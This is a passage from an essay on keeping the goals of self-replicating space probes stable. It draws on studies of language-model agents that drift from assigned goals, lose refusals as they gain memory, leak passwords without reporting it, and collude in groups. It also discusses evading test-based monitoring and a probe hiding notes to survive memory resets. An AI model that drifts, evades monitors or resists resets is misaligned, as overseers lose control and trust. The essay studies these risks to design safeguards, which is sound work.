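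To compare itself with a less-informed version, the probe could start a copy of its original mind and tell it that the lineage now mines moons covered with growing films. A fixed design suits this comparison because the probe always has the original available. The summary is hard to get right, since the same act might be described as "the probe destroyed the only growing thing on the moon" or "the probe collected a mineral crust". Finnveden and colleagues note that good decisions easily sound terrible if the summary leaves out a crucial fact. They would therefore require either a strict definition of a "faithful" summary or very high confidence before the original version may object.

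To check for irrelevant influences, the probe could start ten fresh judges and present the same evidence to each in a different order. If six would spare the film and four would mine it, the order has affected the result. The judges could then compare their reasoning and advise on how to brief further copies. Finnveden and colleagues expect this to remove much, but perhaps not all, of the arbitrariness.

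These checks can miss drift. Ten judges given survey data from the same faulty detector may all make the same mistake, whatever order they receive it in. A less-informed copy may also approve a summary of a plan because it doesn't understand the new concept that makes the plan objectionable. Conversely, the original version might reject a real improvement in understanding. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that methods for preventing drift can also block changes that come from reflection, which many people would want.

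One suggestion is that when a question keeps producing disagreement, a sufficiently cautious institution can refuse to pursue it and choose an option that is certainly not a catastrophe. It could also train simple AI systems to recognise a troublesome argument and keep everyone else away from it. A probe could leave alone every moon that might have life, and would lose little by doing so in a system with plenty of lifeless asteroids. This works less well when doing nothing allows harm. If a comet is about to hit a film that might be alive and the probe could deflect it, doing nothing might break the instruction to protect living things.

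### Can a probe learn and still check itself?

Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, had earlier proposed probes that would spread at almost full speed until they reached the most distant galaxies they could, and only then use their resources to produce welfare. He reasoned that a probe would need perhaps many exabytes for its programs, star charts and technical knowledge, so the instruction to produce welfare might add only one part in a billion, or one gigabyte per exabyte. Error-correcting codes would protect this instruction during the journey.

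Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the idea that advanced AI can be controlled, objected that these codes can't work for software that keeps learning. Shulman replied that Ellen was overstating their role, and that the codes mean only that the same programs remain available for aeons and can evaluate later changes. He agreed that they don't cover every change that could come from learning, but thought learned changes might be stable for other reasons.

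Ellen was not persuaded. He saw a contradiction between a probe that can learn enough to travel through space and found new civilisations and one that can compare its new code with the original. He also thought Shulman had confused a large store of knowledge with a system that adapts. (His further claim, that more flexible lineages would outcompete carefully checked ones, concerns competition between probes.)

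If checking means comparing code bit by bit, Ellen is right that it can't evaluate learning. The comparison would show that a new mining program differs from the original, but not whether the difference is harmful. But there is no contradiction in keeping an unchanged program alongside a learned one and having the first judge the second, since a program can evaluate work it couldn't do itself.

How well this works depends on what the judge has to check. A judging program from launch could test a new way of finding nickel by measuring how much nickel the method finds. It would have more trouble with a new theory of life, because it would have to learn much of the theory to understand what the probe proposed to do. Shulman allows for this by saying that the judging programs may learn to various degrees. Letting them learn answers Ellen's charge of contradiction, but it exposes them to some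 of the same drift. In the exchange, Shulman didn't explain his other reasons for expecting stability, so his reply is not a full defence of his proposal.

Ellen also consulted Forrest Landry, who generalized Shulman's plan as pursuing X until condition Z holds, then carrying out directive Q. Landry doubted that Q would last through a long pursuit of X, that the probe would reliably detect Z, and that Q would have much effect even if the probe detected Z. He compared Q to one person trying to command 100,000 others who are all shouting in an auditorium.

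Landry's doubt that Q would last is reasonable for an adaptable design, because natural selection does not preserve an instruction that has no effect on reproduction. In a fixed design, the codes and checks protect Q just as well as they protect any other instruction.

Detecting Z is a more serious problem. The concept of "the most distant accessible galaxies" depends on the probe's astronomy, which might change. The makers could choose a simpler trigger, such as a date or a number of generations. Ellery's tail of memory cells, which loses one cell at each copying, could count the generations. A simple trigger is easier to detect but may come at the wrong time, for instance when half the target galaxies are still empty.

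Landry argued that if Q were short, it would be too vague to govern such a large system, and if it were long, it would be a burden that the pursuit of X would eliminate. But a directive's size is a poor measure of its control. A single line at the start of a program can decide which of a million later lines the computer runs, and designers would give Q more weight than any other single part of the system. Landry's argument is stronger if he means that all the probe's skills, equipment and habits will have developed to serve X. Q might then redirect new decisions while leaving much of the old activity in place. Researchers have since tested a small version of this situation with language models.

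### Experiments on language model agents

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers learned during training, and on its context, which is the text it takes as input. In the experiments below, the weights stay fixed while an agent (a model that uses tools to carry out a task) works through a long series of steps. A system prompt at the start of the context states the goal. The weights and the prompt resemble a probe's core instructions, and the growing record of the task resembles its mutable state.

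These runs only loosely resemble a probe's mission. They last for dozens of steps, while a probe may work for thousands of years. Nobody built the models to keep one goal for very long periods, and newer models have replaced most of them. Each model also uses its whole context for every decision, whereas a probe's designers might separate its goal from its experience. The results can therefore show whether fixed instructions guarantee fixed conduct, but not how fast probes would drift.

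Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told the model either to maximise profits or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in. News reports and emails then pushed it towards the other goal without ordering it to switch. The main drift score measured how much less of its budget the model invested according to its goal than in a run without pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% gave a score of 0.2, and the maximum was 1.

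When the prompt stated the goal plainly, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the low-emissions goal. A more forceful prompt, which called the assigned goal the model's "one and only goal", significantly reduced drift in every case. Drift thus depended heavily on how the instructions were worded, even though they did not change during a run.

Arike and colleagues also ran a test with the same structure as Shulman's plan. The prompt told the model to pursue profits until it noticed that the fund had reached a certain size, and then return to its real goal, low emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of 16 steps. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no new investments that counted as drift in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). A few sentences of instruction governed its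 new decisions even though the record of its earlier activity was thousands of times as long. This counts against Landry's view that a small directive must be overridden by a large mass of other activity.

The results gave more support to his concern about old activity. Although the prompt told the models to sell the high-emission stocks they already held, they failed to do so more often than they bought new ones. In the worst conditions, even Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed slight drift of this kind. A probe that drifted in the same way might begin work on its new directive but leave the old mines running.

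To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with one meaningless token repeated to the same length. Drift was much lower in nearly every case, so distance from the instructions was probably not the main reason. They then replaced the model's earlier replies with random sentences. The more such examples a model had seen, the more it drifted, which suggests that models were imitating their past behaviour. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call it only suggestive. They also caution that real agents would rarely face such a stark choice between goals or such persistent pressure.

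Training can give a system values that compete with its written instructions. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three coding models a permanent rule and a series of 12 programming tasks, with arguments against the rule in the code comments. In one case, the rule required the model to skip a security check to save time, and the comments contained arguments for security. GPT-5 mini broke the rule more and more often, and by the ninth task it did so in all ten runs. It showed no such drift when the rule put security first and the comments contained arguments for speed.

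The weights and the rule both stayed constant here, and experience determined which prevailed. A probe could have the same conflict if its makers trained its mind and then wrote its goals separately, even with both in read-only memory. The direction of drift also varied between models, since Grok Code Fast 1 gave up a privacy rule under pressure. Saebo and colleagues tested only safety-related values in small programs, and some of the violations may have been failures of skill.

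Read-only storage does help prevent the loss of instructions. Agents on long tasks often summarise their earlier context to save space. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) gave seven models a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company, and later asked them to break it. None did while the rule was in the context. After one round of summarising, which often left the rule out, they broke it in 30% of cases. In another test with three models, violations rose by 50 percentage points when the rule had come from a user, but not at all when it was in a system message that the summariser had to preserve. A probe that condensed its records would need the same protection for any rule it had to keep.

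Memories can also influence decisions to which they are irrelevant. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) stored preferences such as impatience or a concern for cost in the memories of eight models, then gave the models tasks where those preferences should not have applied. The models chose worse tool settings at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 when the memories were neutral. A probe that learned to save fuel at one site might search less carefully for life at another.

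*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest parallel to inheritance. It repeated the investment experiment with newer models, and under pressure alone, all of them kept to their goal for 30 steps with only minor fluctuations. Each model then took over from GPT-4o mini, with the full record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted. Several models that had been stable on their own continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the stated goal, and after a longer run that included a change of goal, only GPT-5.1 did.

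Many of the others identified the correct goal and invested new money accordingly, but they kept the old holdings. Part of the problem was an ambiguous prompt. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when told that the budget included stocks the fund already owned.

The effect also depended on the task. When Menon and colleagues had the models rank patients in a simulated emergency room, with instructions to put insured patients first, most of them recovered from an inherited record of drift. The researchers suspect this is because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, which offers more tools and possible actions. A probe settling a new star system would face a more complicated task than either.

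## Discarding what a probe has learned

If experience can shift a probe's goals while its core instructions stay intact, its makers can limit the shift by erasing what the probe has learned. Each reset returns the mutable state to S₀, so learning can shift the goals only until the next reset.

This makes a large difference over a long lineage, because small changes compound. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that loses 1% of its compliance with safety rules in each generation. A check on any one generation would probably miss such a small loss, but after 50 generations the total loss is about 40%. If every generation starts from the same state, the loss never exceeds 1%. The 1% figure is illustrative, but the same reasoning applies to any steady rate.

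Resets also make a probe easier to test. Suppose it makes one of ten possible observations each day. There are 100,000 possible five-day histories, and the makers could run the probe's mind through all of them before launch. For a single year there are 10³⁶⁵. A probe that restarts every five days would only go through histories that its makers had already tested, and the results would hold for every identical copy. Real observations are much more varied, so the makers could test only a sample, but they could cover short runs far better than long ones. But a reset also restores any mistake in the starting state. If a probe in that state misjudges a certain kind of moon, every copy will misjudge it after every reset.

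### Fresh copies and supervisors

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, proposed an early version of the scheme for software copies of human brains. Operators would run each copy for a short time, then replace it with a fresh copy of the same saved state before its values could diverge. If a job needed knowledge that took longer to acquire, they could have one copy learn it, save that copy's state, and start later copies from there. The new saved state would include any change in values the learning had caused, so it would need its own tests.

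*AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden and colleagues, suggests frequently returning a system to a well-tested state if its work needs little background. A probe could be reset this way while welding pipes or analysing rock samples. For an unclear or important case, such as a mineral film on a warm moon, it would consult several freshly started AI judges.

Majority votes can also remove random drift among systems with slightly different experience. If each of nine systems had an independent 10% chance of having drifted, a majority would have drifted in about one case in 1,100. When there are too many possible plans to vote on, one system can propose a plan and the others can approve or reject it. Voting does not help if all nine have drifted in the same direction.

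Much of a probe's work needs long experience, and Finnveden and colleagues concede that "constantly resetting every system isn't compatible with acting competently in the world." They would let a system doing such work keep its memory and have less experienced systems supervise it. For example, an engineer might think about a problem for a long time, while copies that had spent much less time on it had to approve every new design. The supervisors might not be able to judge the value of each action, but they could still prevent a catastrophe. A supervisor newly started from the original state could see that a proposed mine lay on a protected world, even if it didn't understand why the engineer preferred one shaft to another.

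The supervisors could also simulate important situations to see how the experienced system behaves. But it might behave well in every test and badly only when it recognises an input that no tester could produce. Finnveden and colleagues mention the factors of a very large number, which are hard to find but easy to check. A thousand years of records from one star might be another such input, because simulating them convincingly would take a great deal of computation. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising the system closely whenever such an input appears, or examining its internal computations. The testers might drift too, because they may have to study the same information as the system they test. If a few unaffected testers noticed this, they could have both the system and the other testers reset.

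Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a large institution with plenty of computers could practically eliminate internal drift with such methods. A newly landed probe would have much less computing capacity to run judges and supervisors, although its factory could build more computers later.

In Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson argued that Shulman's scheme of relying on brief copies of one mind could greatly reduce innovation, because copies that had adapted to different tasks might be impossible to merge. The copy that was best on average might be much worse at each task than a specialist. He also doubted that values can easily be separated from the rest of a large mind, which would make differences in values hard to find and remove. This second objection is more of a problem for supervisors, who must find the drift, than for a complete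 reset, which erases everything learned without anyone having to locate the values.

### When to reset

A probe that travels on after building its offspring could erase its memory after every task or each time it leaves a star system. It could also keep its memory for life, because a fixed design requires only that its offspring start with blank memories.

| Schedule | Longest run between resets | What the probe keeps | What it loses |
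|---|---|---|---|
| After each task | Perhaps a month | Only the core instructions | Knowledge of the site and signs of slow change |
| On leaving each star system | About 1,000 years at REPRO's pace | Maps, ore surveys and repair history for the current system | Lessons that would have helped elsewhere |
| Once per generation | The probe's whole life, perhaps 5,000 years | Everything it has learned itself | Everything its ancestors learned |

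Resetting after each task gives the best protection but wastes the most work. If a task takes 30 days and a blank probe spends three of them learning about the site, it will spend a century of every thousand years relearning the same place. It may also miss slow changes. A furnace lining that thins by a millimetre a year looks normal during any one month, so a probe without records would have no warning before the lining failed.

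A probe that is reset when it leaves a star loses less useful knowledge, because its maps and ore surveys are of little use at the next one. But the makers cannot test a thousand-year run in advance, and resetting once per generation gives a probe even longer to drift. In Tipler's version the parent never leaves, so it would never be reset on departure.

The schedules can be combined. A probe could reset its planning system after each task, keep its site map until it leaves, and use a fresh copy of its judging system for each possible sign of life. A fixed clock or circuit should trigger the resets, since a probe that had drifted might otherwise delay them. Ellery and Eiben found that printed neural circuits need individual tuning. Resets must preserve this tuning, because erasing it along with learned habits could leave a machine unable to work.

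*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an alternative to erasure. An agent keeps an unchangeable record of events and periodically corrects its working memory against it. This correction prevents errors from building up as the agent summarises its own summaries. The method would not help a probe that had correctly recorded 200 barren worlds and become too confident that the next one was barren, because the record would support its confidence.

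### Agents that keep their memories

Nobody has tried these schedules on a machine that runs for centuries, but researchers have compared language model agents with and without retained memory. Most of the tests measure whether an agent refuses harmful requests or protects private information, so they show how experience can weaken trained restraints, which is only part of what a probe's makers would need to know.

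In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent work through three rounds of ordinary software problems and store the strategies it learned, without changing its weights. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the stored strategies in its context, it refused only 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

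Shao and colleagues also studied models that trained on their own output, which changes the weights. The models gradually became less safe, and this was hard to reverse. Extra safety training raised one model's rate of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. Deleting a memory is much simpler, so designers have good reason to keep what a probe learns out of its weights.

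Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested whether the content of the memories or merely the extra text was responsible. They let agents gather experience from harmless tasks only, then measured how often the agents carried out harmful ones. They also ran a test that replaced the retrieved experience with additional instructions of equal length. The table gives the percentage of harmful web tasks that succeeded.

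| Model | Before gaining experience | With experience | With other text of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

Removing the experience brought every model back to within three points of its starting level. Agents that kept their memories did not recover, and their safety continued to decline in runs of more than 800 steps. Zhao and colleagues attribute the effect to the content of the memories, nearly all of which showed how to complete a task and almost none of which showed when to stop. Adding memories of refusals made the agents safer, but they then also refused some harmless tasks. A probe that stored memories of earlier probes' disasters might similarly become too cautious to mine.

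The amount of stored memory also affects risk. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave AI office assistants the same test questions after different amounts of routine work. They counted a violation only if the same model answered safely without memory and the unsafe content came from what the assistant had stored. On questions chosen because they tended to cause trouble, violation rates rose to 30–50% for memory systems that searched widely through old records, but mostly stayed at 10–20% for a system that favoured recent events, however long its history. This is the closest experimental support for frequent resets, since forgetting old material kept the risk from growing.

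Shuffling the order of past events did not remove the rise, so the content of the memories mattered more than their sequence. Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested agents that worked on a developer's computer and could expose passwords. Exposures increased with the amount of memory in all seven combinations of model and software, and no agent reported a problem. A probe's makers therefore shouldn't rely on an experienced system to detect that it needs a reset.

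Keeping what an agent has learned also has benefits. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that could revise their own operating rules, memory procedures or tools with identical agents that could not. The self-revising agents completed 47.2% of the later tasks, against 35.7% for the others, but they failed 43.9% of the safety tests, while the unchanged agents failed none. This safety gap is exaggerated, because the researchers had searched for tests that only the self-revising agent would fail. Across all the candidate tests, the self-revising agents failed 32% and the unchanged agents 24%, a smaller but still clear difference.

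*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) tested something close to a probe with fixed instructions and no resets. A language model started with a description of itself as careful. Tallam replaced this with one that favoured quick decisions, let the model store memories under it, and then restored the original. On a scale of decisiveness, the model scored 2.0 at the start, 7.0 after the change and 5.4 after the restoration, so 68% of the shift remained. The experiment used one model and five tasks. A follow-up with two other models also found large differences after the restoration, but any extra text in the context might have produced them.

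Tallam points out that clearing the memory as well would give the model exactly the same input as at the start. A complete reset is therefore guaranteed to work for an agent with fixed weights and all its experience stored as text, but making the reset complete is hard for a probe.

### Facts that act as instructions

A lineage could avoid much relearning if parent probes withheld skills and rules but passed on facts their offspring can check, such as star positions and ore chemistry.

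Even an accurate record can guide behavior as a rule would. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer service agent that stored its past actions and the ratings it received. It behaved safely for about 50 rounds, then gave an undeserved refund and received a high rating. By round 60, its safety had collapsed because it had come to associate refunds with good ratings. In another case, a medical agent with records of reassurance working well recommended deep breathing to someone who had been shot. Seven leading models took similar actions in many of the test cases when they had such records, and in none when they had no memory.

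Telling the models that the memories were "for reference only" lowered the average rate of unsafe actions from 71.8% to 51.4%. Labelling a record as a fact evidently doesn't stop a model from following it as a rule. Dabas and colleagues found that irrelevant preferences also impaired an agent's choices, even when they made up only a small fraction of the memories it retrieved.

*DriftGuard* (2026) tries to separate information from commands automatically. One model scores each stored memory for risk, and another rewrites the risky ones, removing instructions that would control the agent's later behaviour while keeping useful procedures. This could remove an instruction to ignore slime. It would not remove the sentence "the last 200 films of this kind were mineral", which contains no command but could still lead the probe to skip its tests for life. A parent probe can also mislead its offspring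 using only true statements, if it records every barren world and leaves out the doubtful ones.

Designers can get further by restricting where each fact goes. Star positions could enter the navigation system as a table of numbers, and ore chemistry could go only to the refinery. Neither would reach the system that decides which worlds to spare. Similarly, in the agents Al-Tawaha and colleagues studied, a memory could do harm only after the agent retrieved it. A monitor that checked memories at retrieval caught 97% of violations in one setting and 98% in another, although many of its alarms were false. This separation works least well when a decision needs the risky fact. A probe cannot judge whether a film is alive without using chemistry, and the history of similar films is relevant evidence, though it may bias the judgment.

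### What a reset leaves behind

Erasing a probe's memory doesn't undo what it has done. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) makes this point about agents that send money or delete messages: "rolling back the message history does not roll back the world". It proposes tracing an agent's steps backwards to find where the drift began, then listing the changes it has made since. Some of these changes may need explicit repair before the original task can continue.

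Suppose a probe's values drift, and it builds half a mine on a moon covered in slime before it resets. After the reset, it finds excavators, a processing plant and a stockpile of ore. It might reasonably infer that an earlier version had checked the moon and found no life, and finish the mine. The probe would then have returned to the conclusion that the reset erased, because the buildings were still there. To prevent this, the core instructions could require the probe to test the moon again before using anything it finds there. That would be slow, but it would keep the probe from treating the mine as evidence that mining is allowed.

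Faults in tools can be harder to see. In the experiments by Das and colleagues, one agent had written a tool that hid private details only when the user asked, when it should have hidden them by default. Any later agent that used the tool would repeat the mistake, even if its own reasoning was sound. A monitor that read the agents' reasoning prevented about 90% of harmful outputs when the fault lay in rules or memory, but only 55% when it lay in tools or skills. A probe's factory will contain thousands of programs and machine settings, so a thorough reset must restore them all or test them.

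Changes can also survive a reset by passing to offspring. If a parent drifts in year 800 and sends out a modified offspring in year 900, resetting the parent in year 1,000 does not affect the offspring. Only safeguards on copying can prevent this.

Finally, probes can reteach one another what a reset has erased. Suppose ten probes share a star system and one of them resets each century. After a thousand years all ten have reset, but each time, the other nine could have taught the newly blank probe the group's habits. Customs survive in human institutions the same way after every founding member has gone. Resetting all ten probes together would prevent this if any written records were also erased, but the factories would have to run on fixed programs in the meantime.

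Groups can also create new drift. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) describes closed groups of language model agents in which some members first refused dangerous requests but went along with them as the conversation grew. Some justified this as academic exploration. Ellery and Eiben's rule that machines may receive messages but not transmit to one another would prevent this kind of drift, but it would also stop probes from warning their neighbours about a real danger.

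### Whether erasure harms the probe

All of this assumes that the makers may erase a probe's mind whenever they like. If the probe is a moral patient, a being whose interests matter for their own sake, repeated erasure may harm it. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that frequent resets would raise severe ethical problems for human minds and might do so for AI systems. They add that resets might not harm a very different kind of mind, and that it may be possible to design such a mind. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) describe mistreating AI systems and creating dangerous ones as separate risks that acceptable AI development must avoid. Erasing a probe's mind to keep its goals stable reduces the risk that it becomes dangerous but may add to the risk of mistreating it.

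Shulman's answer for brain emulations was that they could consent to being reset. Some people think survival depends on psychological continuity, and for them, replacing a mind with last night's copy may be no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept deletion for the sake of a cause, as soldiers accept the risk of death. But consent means less if the makers designed the mind to give it. With monthly resets, 10¹¹ probes would also go through about 10¹⁵ erasures every thousand years, so even a slight harm each time could add up to a great one. A probe that did not want to lose its memories would have a reason to hide notes for its next version, which would undermine the reset.

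## Adaptability: what a fixed design can and cannot still do

A probe with a fixed design can still respond to much that its makers never saw, because its core instructions can include steps for measuring, comparing and remembering. In the same way, a thermostat follows one rule and still responds to the weather. How much adaptability the probe loses depends on how much it would need to change in a new star system.

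### Five levels of adaptation

A probe can adapt at five levels:

1. It tunes a setting that the designers left open, such as the temperature of a furnace.
2. It chooses among stored responses, such as 50 procedures for extracting nickel.
3. It learns during its own life, working out by trial a procedure that nobody stored.
4. It redesigns the probe, so that its offspring have different bodies from its own.
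5. It revises its goals.

The table compares two lineages with read-only core instructions. One passes its mutable state to its offspring, and the other discards it, as a fixed design requires.

| Level | Memory passed on | Memory discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning | Offspring inherit good settings | Every probe starts from the default settings |
| Choosing responses | Offspring inherit a record of what worked | Every probe tests the responses again |
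| Learning | Knowledge builds up over generations | Each probe learns what one lifetime allows |
| Redesign | Offspring can inherit amendments to the plan, if the core instructions permit them | Only variations already written into the plan |
| Revising goals | The written goals stay, but interpretations can keep shifting | Interpretations shift only until the next reset or generation |

Read-only memory alone does little to prevent adaptation. A chess program can store every game it plays and improve for years without any change to its code. A parent probe can even redesign its offspring without altering the plan, by adding a note with instructions to build the heat shield twice as thick. The lineage loses that improvement only if the parent discards its mutable state, so discarding that state causes much of a fixed design's loss of adaptability.

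How much a lineage loses by discarding what each probe learns depends on how long the lesson takes to learn. Suppose that a factory like REPRO's, which needs 1,000 years to produce its first offspring, must spend another 300 years finding out why its furnace linings crack. If every generation has the same trouble, a fixed lineage takes 1,300 years per generation, while one that passes on the answer loses the 300 years only once. Other lessons take longer than a probe's life to learn. If it takes 6,000 years of observation to find a pattern in the flares of a certain type of star, no factory that works for 5,000 years will find it, but a lineage with inherited records could find it in its second generation.

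A fixed design is meant to stop probes from revising their goals, which is a drawback if the makers chose those goals badly. Suppose the makers believed that all life needs liquid water, and so programmed the probes to spare every world that has some. A probe might later find organisms in a lake of liquid methane. A fixed lineage would keep mining such lakes, whereas an adaptable one could start protecting them. However, the adaptable lineage could also weaken the original rule and mine the worlds with water.

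### Ore, hazards and shared mistakes

Spacecraft in the Solar System can usually rely on instructions from Earth. Hein and Baxter (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, point out that a Mars rover stops or backs away from an unexpected obstacle, and that today's probes wait for orders from Earth when they encounter something new. From Alpha Centauri, a message to Earth and its reply would take more than eight years. Meanwhile, the probe would have to enter orbit in a double-star system, release smaller probes, repair its own faults and decide which observations to prioritize.

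The simplest of the four probe types that Hein and Baxter describe is the Explorer, which carries out a science programme that its makers set before launch. It might recognise features with a neural network trained at home and schedule its tasks with a program whose objectives never change. To compare it with more flexible probes, they use a measure by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel:

Π = Σ ν(μ) γ(g, μ) V(μ, g)

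Here V is the probe's expected reward for pursuing goal g in environment μ, and ν and γ are the weights of each environment and goal. With a single goal, a probe that earns 0.8 in familiar environments and nothing elsewhere scores 0.72 if 90% of environments are familiar. Hein and Baxter conclude that an Explorer's score approaches zero as its environment becomes less like the Solar System. This assumes that the probe earns almost nothing in unfamiliar environments, but a real machine might lose performance more gradually. A fixed design also does not have to be an Explorer, since its read-only instructions can include a program that learns.

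Hein and Baxter consider ore the main problem for the AI of a self-replicating probe, which must adapt the probe's design to the materials in each star system. Asteroids, comets, planets and moons may differ in composition and in how easily a machine can mine them. General processes reduce the difficulty but may yield weaker parts. Sintering, for example, heats grains until they fuse and works on many kinds of loose rock, while high-purity metals and alloys each need a specialised process.

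Weaker material calls for thicker parts, and a read-only plan can allow for this by storing a formula instead of a size:

cross-section = load / safe stress

A strut that carries one million newtons needs a cross-section of 50 square centimetres if its metal can safely bear 200 megapascals, and 100 square centimetres if the metal can bear only 100 megapascals. The instructions stay the same, but the offspring's body suits the local metal. Designers can use this method to replace some redesign with adjustment, provided they foresee which quantities will vary. They also have more to check before launch, because a plan with ten quantities that can each take five values describes nearly ten million different probes. Such a plan also departs from the rigid blueprint that Freitas and Merkle recommend, because one wrong symbol in a formula could alter many parts at once and still leave them fitting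 together.

A new hazard may destroy a probe before it can learn from the encounter. For example, a kind of stellar flare might strike each system once in 20,000 years on average and destroy any factory on the surface. A probe that works for 5,000 years would have about a 22% chance of meeting one, and would not survive it. An adaptable lineage that shared reports from 1,000 systems would record about 50 flares every 1,000 years and could start building underground. The makers of a fixed design can only take general precautions, such as REPRO's buried memory caches, which would protect the plan from a flare but not the factory.

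A mistake in the plan is worse, because every copy shares it. Suppose a seal becomes brittle after 300 years in the cold, but the makers tested it for only 50. Probes on short flights arrive safely, and those on longer flights die on the way. A parent that listens for its offspring's radio reports might notice that none arrive from the distant ones, and start aiming for nearer stars. It can't improve the seal, and its offspring don't inherit what it learned, so they must lose probes of their own before they notice the pattern. If each parent launches nine probes and loses three before it changes its targets, the fixed lineage loses a third of its offspring in every generation.

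### Circuits that need adjustment

Even a probe that met identical conditions everywhere would need to adjust itself, because manufacturing varies. Ellery and Eiben called it a "quandary" that their printed neural circuits need tuning but must not learn. They had begun to explore circuits that learn during operation, but assumed that the finished machine would not include them.

Allowing each weight just enough adjustment to correct printing errors could still let learning change a neuron's total input far more than the errors did, because random errors largely cancel while learned changes can all push the same way. For example, an artificial neuron with 1,000 inputs of strength 1, half with a weight of +1 and half with −1, has a total input of zero. If printing alters each weight at random by about 5%, the total typically shifts by about 1.6. A range of 10% per weight would be enough to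 correct these errors, but a learning process that moved every weight by 10% in the direction that raised the total would shift it by 100.

Designers could instead give each neuron only two adjustable settings, one that scales all its inputs together and one that shifts the total. This would correct the average error without letting the neuron learn a new response to each input, though some patterns of input would still produce slightly wrong results.

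A probe that runs for thousands of years will need to retune itself repeatedly as its components age, so its parent can't just remove the tuning equipment before launch once the circuit works. The probe can retune without learning from its work if it always tunes against stored test signals with known correct answers. For example, adjusting a life detector until it gives the right reading for a standard sample is only calibration, but if the probe adjusts the detector until the mine runs smoothly, it is learning and may learn to overlook life.

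Learning also needs hardware that every parent must build for its offspring. *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization* (Hein, 2016) estimates the mass of a probe with about as much computing power as a human brain, using technology expected around 2050. The probe would carry 40 tonnes of computers, 100 tonnes of solar cells and 100 tonnes of radiators to shed heat, and could run at full power only near a star. A less capable AI would be easier to build from local ore, so designers have a practical reason to give up some adaptability, whatever they think about value drift.

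### An illustrative model

A simple model can show how much the lost adaptability matters to a whole lineage. The numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. Each probe builds two copies and then stops reproducing. Each copy has a 0.8 chance of reaching a new site and reproducing there, unless the site is one that defeats the fixed design. If a share u of sites does so, the fixed lineage grows in each generation by a factor of

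R = 2 × 0.8 × (1 − u) = 1.6(1 − u)

The lineage spreads as long as R is greater than 1, which requires u to be below 37.5%. It reaches 10¹¹ probes after ln(10¹¹) / ln(R) generations.

A lineage that grows on average can still die out early through bad luck. Each copy succeeds with probability p = 0.8(1 − u). When R is above 1, the chance that the descendants of one working probe eventually die out is ((1 − p)/p)².

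| Share of sites that defeat the design | Growth per generation | Generations to reach 10¹¹ probes | Chance that one probe's line dies out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 54 | 6% |
| 10% | 1.44 | 70 | 15% |
| 20% | 1.28 | 103 | 32% |
| 30% | 1.12 | 224 | 62% |
| 37.5% | 1.00 | Never | 100% |

An adaptable lineage that could handle every site would follow the first row. If the fixed design fails at a tenth of sites, the fixed lineage needs 16 more generations to reach the same size. At 1,000 years per generation, that is a delay of 16,000 years, which is short for an expansion that takes millions of years. The makers can reduce the risk of early extinction by launching ten probes instead of one, and raise the limit on u by having each probe build more copies. With nine copies, as in REPRO's case, the lineage would spread even if its design failed at 86% of sites.

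The adaptable lineage is faster, but its goals can drift. If each probe has a 1% chance of drifting from the makers' goals, and the descendants of a drifted probe never return to them, 58% of probes (0.99⁵⁴) still have those goals after 54 generations. With a 0.1% chance, 95% do.

At the higher drift rate, the adaptable lineage has about 61 billion faithful probes after 54 generations, while the fixed lineage, with a tenth of sites defeating it, has only 360 million. In general, the adaptable lineage produces faithful probes faster whenever its drift rate d is below u, because their number grows by a factor of 1.6(1 − d) per generation, compared with 1.6(1 − u) for the fixed lineage. But at the higher drift rate, the adaptable lineage also has 44 billion drifted probes. If each does more than 1.4 times as much harm as a faithful probe does good, the makers would have been better off launching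 nothing. At the lower drift rate, that threshold is 18 times.

The case for a fixed design grows stronger with distance. Reaching the far edge of the galaxy might take 20,000 generations of probes, and a drift rate of 0.1% per generation would leave only about two in a billion faithful by then. Keeping 95% of them faithful would require a drift rate of about one in 390,000 per generation.

All these results assume that sites succeed or fail independently, but the brittle seal would fail everywhere. Suppose the plan has a 10% chance of containing a mistake that defeats it at every site. The average share of bad sites is still 10%, but the fixed lineage now has a 90% chance of growing at full speed and a 10% chance of failing completely. Launching ten probes, or having each build nine copies, would not reduce that 10% chance.

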